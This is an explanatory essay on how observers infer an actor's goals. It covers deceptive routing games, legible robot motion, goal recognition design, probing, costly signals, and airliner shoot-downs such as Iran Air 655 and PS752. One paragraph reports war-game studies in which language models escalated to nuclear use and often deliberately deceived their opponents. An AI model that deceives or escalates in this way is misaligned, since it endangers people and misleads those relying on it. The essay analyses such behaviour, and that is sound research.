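Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) calculates approximate equilibria for a traveller who wants an easy route to one of two places and an opponent who can make roads harder to travel. In one version, the opponent initially believes there is a 60% chance that the traveller is heading for the first place and a 40% chance for the second. A traveller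 bound for the first place starts along the usual route there 89% of the time and along the route to the second place 11% of the time. A traveller bound for the second place starts along the route to the first 81% of the time.

If the opponent sees the traveller start along the first place's route, the probability that it is going there is:

0.6 × 0.89 / (0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.81) = 0.62

The observation raises the probability by only two percentage points, and seeing the other route would lower it to 46%. The opponent learns the destination for certain only when the routes divide, and until then has to guess which roads to attack. This uncertainty reduces the traveller's expected cost from 19.6 to 14.5. The traveller varies its behaviour just enough to make it poor evidence of its goal, as buyers do when they sometimes refuse a good price.

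The opponent can have a secret too, such as which roads it can attack. In a version of the game where each side could have one, the traveller's expected cost was 18.8 with no secrets, 14.7 if only the traveller had a secret, and 20.3 if only the opponent did. When both had secrets, it was 18.4, so the two advantages nearly cancelled out. These figures apply to one small map and assume that both sides know the probabilities of each secret and play almost perfectly.

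The best deception doesn't always maximise uncertainty. In one of Rostobaya and colleagues' examples, the traveller begins 80% sure which kind of opponent it faces. The opponent hides its abilities so that the traveller stays 80% sure, because lowering that to 50% wouldn't leave the traveller any worse off. Suttle and colleagues apply the same principle to an observer that can block roads. Their deceiver chooses paths that give the observer little information useful for deciding which roads to block. If the observer would block the same roads whatever the deceiver's goal, being deceived about that goal does it no harm.

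### Whom do people find suspicious?

Human guards face the same problem but calculate less. In the 2026 study of suspicious behaviour, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues asked 30 people to watch robots and vehicles in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. The participants knew that some of these actors might be trying to steal boxes, sabotage a scanner or bring together chemicals that could make explosives. They could press "Suspicious" and then "Stop", or declare the actor safe.

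Some actors went directly to a safe or dangerous goal. Others approached a dangerous goal in one of three less direct ways. Loiterers went straight to the edge of the area where that goal became most probable, moved at random, and then carried on. Ambiguous actors kept a safe goal about as likely as the dangerous one. Deceptive actors repeatedly went halfway to the dangerous goal and then turned off towards a random place.

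| Behaviour | Called suspicious | Stopped | Average steps before suspicion | Average further actions before stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| Direct to dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Ambiguous | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 2.6 |
| Deceptive detours | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 4.4 |

Participants called all four kinds of dangerous actor suspicious at similar rates, with direct approaches slightly ahead. They then watched loiterers for about eight more actions before stopping them, two to three times as long as they watched the other dangerous actors. The study's conclusion that loitering was the most suspicious behaviour therefore holds only for how long suspicion lasted.

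Deception delayed suspicion but did not prevent it. Actors that behaved ambiguously or took detours got to within about 11 steps of the nearest dangerous goal before participants became suspicious, compared with about 15 for actors that loitered or approached directly. Actors that took detours also took more steps before raising suspicion, but this is partly because their routes were longer, so distance from the goal is better evidence that the deception worked.

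Every loiterer in the study was heading for a dangerous goal, so the results don't show whether people can recognise an innocent loiterer. But participants could see only movements, and a harmless robot wandering in the same place would have looked the same until the dangerous one resumed its approach. Someone waiting for a friend outside a secure building may therefore be suspected as readily as an intruder, and for longer than a deceiver who keeps moving.

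Danger was also far more common in the study than it usually is, since four of the five behaviours led to a dangerous goal. Where danger is rare, most of the actors suspected by guards who suspect 23% of harmless actors would be harmless, as with the drone alarms. If the guards suspected harmless loiterers as often as dangerous ones, their suspicion would not help them tell which loiterers were dangerous.

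## Can agents make their goals easier to read, or be tested for them?

So far, the observer has mostly relied on whatever behaviour it happened to see. It can do better if the actor moves in a way that shows its goal early, or if somebody arranges the environment so that routes to different goals separate sooner. The observer can also seek out evidence, or provoke a reaction that reveals something about the actor.

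### Moving to show a goal

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. The shortest path suits both cups for most of the way, so a person watching can't tell which one the arm will take. If the arm first swings out to the right, the person knows sooner. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the first movement predictable and the second legible. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently:

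predictable path = the path with the highest P(path | goal)

legible path = the path with the highest P(goal | path so far)

Suppose the arm starts straight ahead with probability 0.4 whichever cup it is reaching for. It swings to the right with probability 0.1 if it is reaching for the right-hand cup and 0.01 if it is reaching for the left. The straight start is more predictable, but an observer who considered the cups equally likely beforehand would still give the right-hand cup a 50% chance. Seeing the swing would raise that to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or 91%. Predictable motion also reveals the goal when an efficient path to one goal would be a poor path to any other, for example if the cups are at opposite ends of the table.

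Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. Participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching movement, predicted the goal and rated their confidence. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that exaggeration helps only up to a point, beyond which the movement confused people and made them less confident. Applying Bayes' rule to the two cups doesn't predict this. If a very wide swing had a probability of 0.001 when the goal was the right-hand cup and 0.00001 when it was the left, the right-hand cup would come out at 99%. But people can also consider other explanations, such as a fault in the arm, and strange movements make those more likely.

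A robot can also use legible motion to show what it thinks somebody else wants. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which a person steers towards an object while the robot guesses which one and helps. In a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction, 20 people stopped halfway and named the target they thought the robot had inferred. They were right in 54% of trials with ordinary help, 96% with moderately legible help and 99% with strongly legible help. On a real arm, legible help reduced the effort of 15 users by 27%, though the task took 12% longer.

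The accuracy figures may overstate how well the method works. Participants knew their own target, so whenever the robot had understood it, they could answer correctly just by assuming that it had. Liu and colleagues didn't test cases in which the robot was confident but wrong. In those cases, showing its belief could help the user correct the robot, but could also make the mistake harder to override. Some users found the strongly legible version too assertive.

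### Which intention to show

When two agents have to get past each other, their destinations may be the wrong thing to signal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compares five ways of controlling a robot. In the experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while the robot came the other way. For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

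| What the robot signalled | Time before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side that was already emerging | 1.63 s | 23% |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

People in a hallway needed to know which side the robot would take. Signalling its destination was no better than signalling nothing, because they could already see which end it was heading for.

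The timing measure doesn't capture only what people understood, since a robot that moves aside early widens the gap even if nobody notices. In questionnaires, participants didn't report working out where the robot was heading any faster with one method than another. The best evidence that signalling itself helps comes from the robot that chose a side at random. It settled encounters almost a second earlier than the robot that signalled nothing, while doing only slightly more of the avoiding. The benefit also held when people were distracted. When another 45 people answered questions on a phone as they walked, the best method settled encounters 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 0.81 seconds for no signal.

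### Arranging the environment

An actor that isn't trying to be readable may still reveal its goal early if the layout leaves it little choice. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) measures how early a layout forces this with worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for at least two different goals. Once an optimal actor has taken more actions than that, an observer that sees every action knows its goal.

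In their example, passengers enter an airport hall and head left for domestic flights or right for international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the score is 4. One barrier directly in front of the entrance makes everyone turn immediately and cuts the score to 0. Neither route gets longer, because passengers have to make the same sideways steps anyway. Turn-only lanes on roads similarly show where a car is going before it turns.

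Keren and colleagues score a pair of goals by having a planner control two imaginary agents, one heading for each goal. The score is the number of steps the agents take together before they part. The planner penalizes shared steps slightly less, which keeps the agents together for as long as possible without making either leave an optimal route. With more than two goals, the planner repeats this for every pair and takes the highest score. A second program then looks for actions to forbid. It considers only actions in the two complete plans that stay together longest, and it rejects any change that would make the best route to any goal worse.

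Within a 30-minute limit, this program improved 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in a delivery domain and 9% in Block Words. Where it found an improvement, the score typically fell by three or four steps, though only by one in Block Words. Many environments therefore can't be improved without making some journeys longer, because some goals need the same first steps, as when cars bound for different exits share part of a roundabout.

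The guarantee also assumes that actors behave optimally, so it fails if a passenger takes a detour. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) extends the measure to actors that behave suboptimally. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* deals with observers that miss some actions, and improves the design by choosing where to put sensors. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) trains a model to predict the score for a given pattern of behaviour, including inefficient behaviour, and uses it to search for better layouts. In experiments, the resulting environments made people's goals easier to recognise.

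A designer can change rewards as well as routes. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) studies how a leader can set incentives so that followers of different hidden types behave differently. For example, if a shop offers a discount for slow delivery, customers in a hurry will tend to refuse it.

### Choosing where to look

Most goal recognition methods take the observations as given. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) instead lets the observer decide when and where to watch. In its example, a household robot has to clean the bathroom, fetch food and open the right door for a person who is about to leave. Watching the person all day would make the prediction easy, but the robot would not get the bathroom cleaned. The model therefore assigns a cost to each household action, observation and wrong prediction, and the aim is to find the plan with the lowest total cost.

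The best place to look is often where the actor's possible goals would lead to different observations, even if the actor is more likely to be somewhere else. If a driver is heading for either the school or the motorway and every route to both crosses a bridge, a camera on the bridge will certainly record the car but won't help tell the goals apart. A camera on the school road helps even if it records nothing, because the car's absence is evidence that the driver is heading for the motorway.

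*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) tested this idea on grids with three candidate goals and an observer that could see only five cells ahead. The observer succeeded if it ended up giving the true goal a probability above 50%. In the easiest setting on a small grid, an observer that moved at random succeeded 24% of the time, and one that searched for the actor and then followed it succeeded 66% of the time. An observer that also learned from not seeing the actor, and moved towards the actor's most likely position, succeeded 82% of the time. On a large grid with a distant actor, the three observers succeeded 12%, 16% and 60% of the time, respectively.

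A more general method, which planned several moves ahead, matched the best observer in the easiest setting but reached only 30% in the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it couldn't look far enough ahead, since it searched only four steps on average on large grids. They also assume that the actor doesn't react to the observer, which would be unrealistic if the actor were a person who noticed a robot following them.

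### Probing for a reaction

Probing makes use of that reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed an automated car that tests whether another driver is paying attention. The car chooses movements that maximise:

(uncertainty before the response − uncertainty after it) + λ × driving reward

Entropy measures the car's uncertainty about whether the other driver is attentive or distracted. It is highest when the car considers both equally likely and zero when the car is certain. λ sets the weight of the driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions. To predict what a probe would reveal, the car uses a model of how attentive and distracted drivers would each respond.

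Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes concentrating on the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. An automated car tested their attention by edging into their lane, braking in front of them or creeping into a junction. Attentive drivers tended to slow down or keep their distance, and distracted drivers reacted less. The testing car estimated drivers' attention more accurately than one that only observed them. It also backed off, for example by returning to its own lane, when the driver seemed distracted.

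The study inferred drivers' attentiveness rather than their goals, although the same calculation would work for goals. Its model assumes that a driver's state stays fixed, but Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. They didn't test whether drivers would accept being probed, and they used a simulator, where a crash couldn't hurt anyone.

Reducing uncertainty isn't always worth the risk. Suppose a car waiting to pull out thinks there is a 10% chance that an approaching driver is distracted. Waiting for a gap carries a penalty of 10. Pulling out carries no penalty if the driver is attentive and a penalty of 1,000 if the driver is distracted. The expected penalty for pulling out is therefore 100, compared with 10 for waiting, so the car should wait.

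Suppose the car can edge forward first. An attentive driver would slow down 90% of the time, and a distracted one 20% of the time for some other reason. If the driver slows, the chance that the driver is distracted falls to 2.4%, but pulling out still has an expected loss of 24. The car should wait whether or not the driver slows, so the probe doesn't help it decide, even though it removes about a third of the car's uncertainty on average.

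If only 1% of distracted drivers would slow down, a driver who slows has a 0.12% chance of being distracted, so the car can then pull out at an expected cost of 1.2. Including the times when the driver doesn't slow and the car has to wait, the average cost falls from 10 to about 3. Edging forward is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 7 to the expected cost. If a collision while edging forward also costs 1,000, this means that fewer than about 7% of distracted drivers would hit the car.

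Some probes carry much less risk. In *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control* (Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, 2022), an assistive robot changes the situation so that the user's next command reveals more about their goal. For example, if two cups lie in the same direction, the arm could move to a point between them, where pushing the joystick left or right would show which one the user wants.

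### When is a stated goal believable?

Asking an agent about its goal is often easier than probing for it. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed observers a simulated person and robot working together to collect one of four gems. When the person asked the robot to unlock the blue door, observers could largely rule out two gems immediately, because the person could reach the green gem without help and the red gem was closer to a different door. With instructions, observers identified the goal sooner and agreed with one another more. But the experimenters wrote every instruction to fit the team's real plan, so the study did not cover agents with a reason to lie.

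Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Such a statement is evidence of the speaker's goals only if agents with different goals would say different things. A robot meeting another agent in a hallway has no reason to signal left and then go right, because both want to avoid a collision. A buyer's claim that it can't pay more than $100 is weak evidence, because almost any buyer would gain if the seller believed it. When interests partly agree, some statements are more credible than others. The same buyer has good reason to tell the truth about wanting headphones for long flights, since a lie would get it the wrong headphones.

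What agents say about their goals also becomes more reliable if someone checks it afterwards and punishes lies, as can happen when a drone leaves the route its operator shared. Without such checks, the observer needs a signal that would be hard to fake.

Suppose the headphone shop sends detailed quotes only to agents that pay a $5 deposit, which comes off the price if they buy. Genuine customers buy 60% of the time, so the deposit costs them $2 on average. A rival checking prices never buys and loses the full $5. If a quote is worth $3 to each, the customer pays the deposit and the rival doesn't. If it is worth $8, both pay and the shop can't tell them apart. If it is worth $1, neither pays.

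A costly signal separates honest agents from imitators when it costs honest agents less than they gain by being believed, and costs imitators more than they would gain. The difference in cost matters more than the amount. A nonrefundable $5 fee for a quote worth $3 would fail because it would put off customers as well as rivals. A signed mandate is hard to forge, but it shows only that an agent has permission to buy, not that it will.

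Agents can also fake movements with little effort. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a system that can make simulated reaching movements as clear or as ambiguous as its user wants. An exaggerated movement is therefore good evidence of a partner's goal but not of an opponent's, unless faking it would take the opponent much more time or effort. In the airport hall, an international passenger who wanted to look like a domestic one could take one step to the left and then head right, adding only two steps to the journey. The barrier therefore reveals the goals of honest passengers much better than those of deceptive ones.

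### What honest agents give up

Honest agents have reasons not to be readable. If a buyer's agent shows how much it wants the headphones, the buyer may pay more. Drivers who learn by probing that an automated car always gives way can cut in front of it whenever they like. The airport barrier shows each passenger's likely destination to everyone in the hall, including a thief looking for people about to leave the country.

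*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures this exposure as goal revelation, the average amount by which watching an agent's path reduces an observer's uncertainty about its goal, given the observer's prior. If a driver has four equally likely destinations, the observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. If all four routes begin on the same road, that stretch reveals nothing. If the road then forks, with two destinations on each branch, the driver's choice of branch reveals one bit. To reveal nothing, the driver would have to drive the same way whatever the destination, and would usually fail to reach it.

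Complete privacy is therefore impractical, but agents can often limit what they reveal to what others need. In the hallway study, signalling a passing side helped but signalling a destination didn't, so a robot could keep its destination private without inconveniencing the people it met. Avoiding a collision usually takes only a few seconds' notice of the next movement. The conflict is harder to resolve in bargaining, where the seller can profit from the information the buyer wants to hide.

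Even voluntary disclosure can put pressure on agents that prefer privacy. As more harmless drone operators broadcast their identities, operators who stay silent look more suspicious. An operator with a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as a journalist filming a factory, must then choose between revealing their identity and attracting suspicion. One compromise is to let operators prove to a trusted registry that a flight is authorised, so that the guards can confirm the authorisation without learning who is flying or why.

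## What happens when a purpose is misread, and how should an observer act while unsure?

An observer can misread an actor's purpose in three ways. It can see a hostile purpose in a harmless actor, such as a lost hobbyist whose drone strays towards a runway. It can see a harmless purpose in a hostile actor, as a deceiver intends. It can also see a purpose where there is only a malfunction or an accident. For example, a drone that loses its satellite signal may drift over a power station, and an observer choosing from a list of candidate goals will pick one even though nobody is steering the drone.

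Guarding against one misreading can make the opposite one more likely. In May 1987, the crew of the American frigate USS Stark tracked an Iraqi jet without firing at it, and the jet hit the ship with missiles, killing 37 sailors. US commanders in the Persian Gulf then received revised rules, which stressed that they didn't have to wait to be shot at before firing. The following year, a crew working under those rules shot down an airliner.

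### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The most detailed account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which draws on the ship's recordings. The American military was investigating itself, so the report's judgements about blame deserve more caution than its timings.

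The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off. The airfield served military aircraft as well as airliners, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of possible Iranian action over the holiday weekend. The Airbus was also 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the airline schedule on board the ship.

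About three minutes after the Airbus took off, a crew member reported a transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because he had pointed his equipment at the airfield when the Airbus took off, and it kept checking that area while the Airbus flew away. The table compares what the captain heard or believed with what the investigation found.

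| What the captain heard or believed | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| The aircraft was sending an F-14's code | It sent the same civilian code throughout the flight |
| It was descending | It climbed continuously until the missiles hit |
| It was speeding up | It had gradually gone from about 300 to 385 knots during the climb |
| It was off the usual airline route | It was 3.4 nautical miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide |
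| It was ignoring warnings | The pilots were probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency |

Some people nearby read the aircraft correctly. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of another American ship, USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

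The aircraft's climb was the best evidence that it wasn't attacking, since an attacking aircraft would be more likely to descend. The ship's computers recorded the altitude correctly, but the large screens in front of the captain didn't show it. In the last minute, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of an explanation unconsciously changes the data to fit it.

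The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General Crist thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral Crowe thought it probably did not determine the captain's decision. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

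The misreading also continued after the encounter. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and outside its corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concludes that the unit's operator probably mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

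The unit's direction indicator was wrong by 105 degrees, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport, which lay to the southeast, would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator classified the airliner as a threat at 06:13:56. According to Iran, he tried to report it to his command 23 seconds later, but the message didn't get through. He fired 20 seconds after that, although his orders required approval first. Half a minute later, he fired again.

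An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Iran's own timings show that the operator fired 43 seconds after classifying the target, still very little time to discover a fault in the equipment.

Other evidence pointed to an airliner. The fault changed the apparent direction of an aircraft but should not have hidden that it was climbing. The airliner's transponder was working, although the unit's Russian equipment may not have been able to read its signal. The Iranian military had also approved the flight's departure, so part of the organisation that shot the airliner down knew it was there.

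Nine airliners had left the same airport earlier that morning, eight of them after Iran's missile attack. If the fault was already present, the operator had probably seen several harmless flights that also seemed to come from Iraq. Iran says the fault arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and that the unit then stayed on standby until five minutes before the airliner took off. The Canadian investigators doubt that a unit on the highest alert would have stayed on standby for over an hour. Their doubt is reasonable, but they had no access to the unit's records, and Canada had lost 55 citizens on the airliner.

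### Recent cases and the part played by automation

The best-documented recent case of a misread purpose occurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the crew mistook two fighters returning to their aircraft carrier for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The two aviators in the downed fighter ejected safely, and a missile aimed at the second fighter passed one or two plane lengths behind it. The US Navy published its investigation in December 2025.

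This error happened partly because the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft wasn't working, and the people on duty didn't know. To them, a friendly aircraft with no identification on the screen looked the same as a missile. The navy found related software faults across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting problems in the ships' combat system.

But the cruiser's crew decided to fire, and the investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to the captain. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists poor coordination and a lack of joint training as causes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable.

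Much less is established about a case from 2026. On 1 March, US time, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. TWZ relays a press report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible. Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) describes a television interview in which Iranian pilots claimed that their raid had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

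New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether crew or software failed to recognise the American jets. The question is fair, but it isn't evidence that an automated system made the mistake.

In the other case, an American F-16 went down near Iran on 4 December. The US military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). It did not say whether that aircraft had shot the F-16 down (Political Wire, 2026, *Downed F-16 Fighter Jet 'Incorrectly Targeted' by Own Side*). Nothing made public by 6 December showed that automation played a role.

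### How a misreading can confirm itself

An observer's precautions against an attack can provoke the behaviour it fears. Before the Airbus took off, Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and another warship approached the boats at high speed, and two of the boats turned towards them. The Americans took the turn as a sign of hostile intent. The earlier shots were good evidence of that, but the turn added little, because even a crew that wanted no fight might turn to face two approaching warships.

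An observer interpreting another agent's reaction has to allow for its own part in causing it. Suppose a patrol boat meets an unknown boat and thinks there is a 25% chance that it is hostile. A hostile boat would turn to face the patrol 80% of the time, however the patrol approached. A harmless boat would do so 10% of the time if the patrol kept its distance, but 60% of the time if the patrol came at it fast. The patrol speeds towards the boat, which turns to face it. The patrol should now put the chance that the boat is hostile at about 31%. If it ignored the effect of its own approach and used the 10% figure, it would put the chance at about 73%.

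If the patrol uses the figure for keeping its distance, the probability that the boat is hostile rises to:

0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.73

With the correct figure of 0.6, it rises only to 0.31. The patrol mistook the effect of its own approach for evidence about the other boat.

If both sides make this mistake, they can end up in a fight that neither wants. Suppose two harmless agents each think there is a 10% chance that the other is hostile. Each takes a precaution at any sign of danger, and each believes that a hostile agent is three times as likely as a harmless one to take one. Each agent's estimate rises to 25% after the other's first precaution, 50% after the second and 75% after the third. But a harmless agent that felt threatened would have taken the same precautions, so they were not evidence of hostility.

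An observer may also think another agent has reacted when it has not. One officer on the Vincennes recalled that the Airbus seemed to veer towards another American ship after the captain ordered his crew to aim a targeting radar at the plane. The recordings show that its course hardly changed.

### Hostile attribution in people and language models

Some people are more inclined than others to see hostility in ambiguous behaviour, a tendency psychologists call hostile attribution bias. In *Social Cognition and Children's Aggressive Behavior* (1980), Dodge led 90 boys to believe that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. The boys generally retaliated when the damage was clearly deliberate and held back when the other boy had clearly meant well. When his intention was unclear, aggressive boys tended to respond as if he had meant harm, while the others tended to respond as if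 he had not.

*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef et al., 2019) combined 111 studies with more than 29,000 participants and confirmed that children who see hostile intent in others tend to behave more aggressively. The strength of this link varied widely and depended on how emotionally involved the children were. The link doesn't prove that seeing hostile intent causes aggression. Aggressive children may also meet more real hostility, which would make their expectations partly accurate.

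In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated to some degree, often through arms races and, in rare cases, by using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, as one would expect if each side's precautions and warnings fed the other's fears.

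These simulations are better evidence about escalation than about misreading. Payne's models often deceived their opponents deliberately, so an opponent that expected the worst could be right. The games also began with a nuclear crisis, which made nuclear weapons use more likely than in an ordinary dispute. A better test of hostile attribution would give one model a harmless reason for an alarming action, then ask the other to explain that action before choosing its response.

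### When is the probability high enough to act?

An observer that can't be certain has to compare the costs of its possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the actor is hostile. If the observer acts against it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a wrongful act. If the observer does nothing, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss, meaning the harm a hostile actor would do. Acting has the lower expected cost when:

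p > cost of a wrongful act / (cost of a wrongful act + cost of a miss)

If acting against a harmless actor does 100 units of harm and failing to act against a harmful one does 50, the observer should act only when the probability that the actor is harmful exceeds 100 / 150, or about 0.67. If failing to act does 900 units of harm instead, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the rule can justify acting against an actor that is probably harmless.

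The harm done by acting against a harmless agent depends on who that agent might be. Suppose the captain of the Vincennes had thought there was a 60% chance of an attack, a 30% chance that the aircraft was an F-14 on a harmless patrol, and a 10% chance that it was an airliner. An F-14 carries two people, the Airbus carried 290, and the attack on the Stark had killed 37. If he held fire, the expected number of deaths would be 0.6 × 37, or about 22. If he fired, it would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 290, or about 30, not counting the deaths of actual attackers.

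On these figures, holding fire is the better choice if there is even a one-in-ten chance that the aircraft is an airliner. A captain might reasonably give more weight to his own crew, and an attack could have killed more than 37 people. Still, the example shows that the false F-14 report was so damaging because it made an attack seem more likely and, by seeming to rule out an airliner, made a mistake seem less serious.

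The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose acting against a non-hostile actor causes a loss of 100, and failing to act against a hostile one causes a loss of 50. If an observer assigns each actor in a group a 90% probability of being hostile, but only 60% of them are, it will act against all of them, at an average loss of 0.4 × 100 = 40. Doing nothing would have led to an average loss of 0.6 × 50 = 30. Too little confidence can be even worse. If the observer assigns a probability of 60% when 90% are hostile, it will do nothing, at an average loss of 45, when acting would have reduced that to 10.

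Repeated reports can make an observer overconfident if it treats them as independent when they aren't. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% chance that an aircraft is hostile, then hears three reports that it is descending, each four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile. If the reports are independent, the probability rises to 88%, which is above the 67% threshold. If two of the reports just repeat the first, it should rise only to 31%. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the claim that the Airbus was descending, but the investigators couldn't establish that they had concluded this independently.

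### Plans that are safe under several goals

Sometimes the observer doesn't need a precise probability because it can choose an action that works reasonably well whatever the actor wants. The contingency planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested does this by choosing first movements that suit several possible futures. In this example with invented penalties, an automated car approaches another car waiting at a side road.

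| Action | Cost if the other car pulls out | Cost if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow down gently | 20 | 3 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 40 |

Slowing down gently has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the other car will pull out is between about 0.3% and 79%. Forecasts of 10% and 60% lead to the same action, so even a large forecast error does no harm within that range. If the other car then starts to move, the automated car can brake harder.

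Such options are often easier to find before an encounter than during it. By the time the Iranian operator saw the Ukrainian airliner, his choices were to fire or to risk a missile strike on Tehran. Hours earlier, Iran could have closed the airspace around the capital. That would have delayed passengers but kept them out of danger if an attack came. The Canadian investigators criticise Iran, which had judged the risk of misidentification there to be low, for leaving the airspace open.

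### Waiting and asking

Waiting is useful when the observer can learn something in the meantime. The captain of the Vincennes had planned to fire when the Airbus was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10. This gave his crew roughly another minute and a half, but the most important new information they gave him in that time was false.

A quick check can be worth a great deal. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that an aircraft is hostile, and a wrongful act and a miss cost 100 and 50. Acting immediately has an expected cost of 30. Checking the altitude adds 2 to the cost because of the delay. A hostile aircraft would be descending with probability 0.9 and a harmless one with probability 0.05. If the observer acts only when the aircraft is descending, the expected cost of its mistakes is:

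0.3 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 50 = 5

Including the loss from the delay, the total is 7 instead of 30. The observer has to read the altitude correctly, so they should check the instrument itself rather than ask someone who is already convinced.

Asking the actor can also help, if the actor can hear the question. A few minutes before the Vincennes fired, its crew challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, which replied that it was on a search mission and would stay away. The Airbus didn't reply when challenged, but its silence was weak evidence of hostile intent. Some of the warnings went out on a military frequency, and its pilots probably weren't listening to the civilian distress frequency either. The investigators also found that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for.

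Suppose a hostile pilot has a 95% chance of staying silent when questioned, and an airline pilot, who probably isn't listening, has an 80% chance. Silence would then raise the probability that the pilot is hostile from 40% to only 44%, and repeating the question would not raise it further if nobody is listening to that channel. On a channel where only 5% of airline pilots would fail to answer, the same silence would raise it to 93%.

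Observers also need a rule for when their superiors don't answer. The Iranian operator fired after failing to reach his command, although his orders required approval. If an action can't be undone and the person who must approve it doesn't answer, the observer should treat it as refused.

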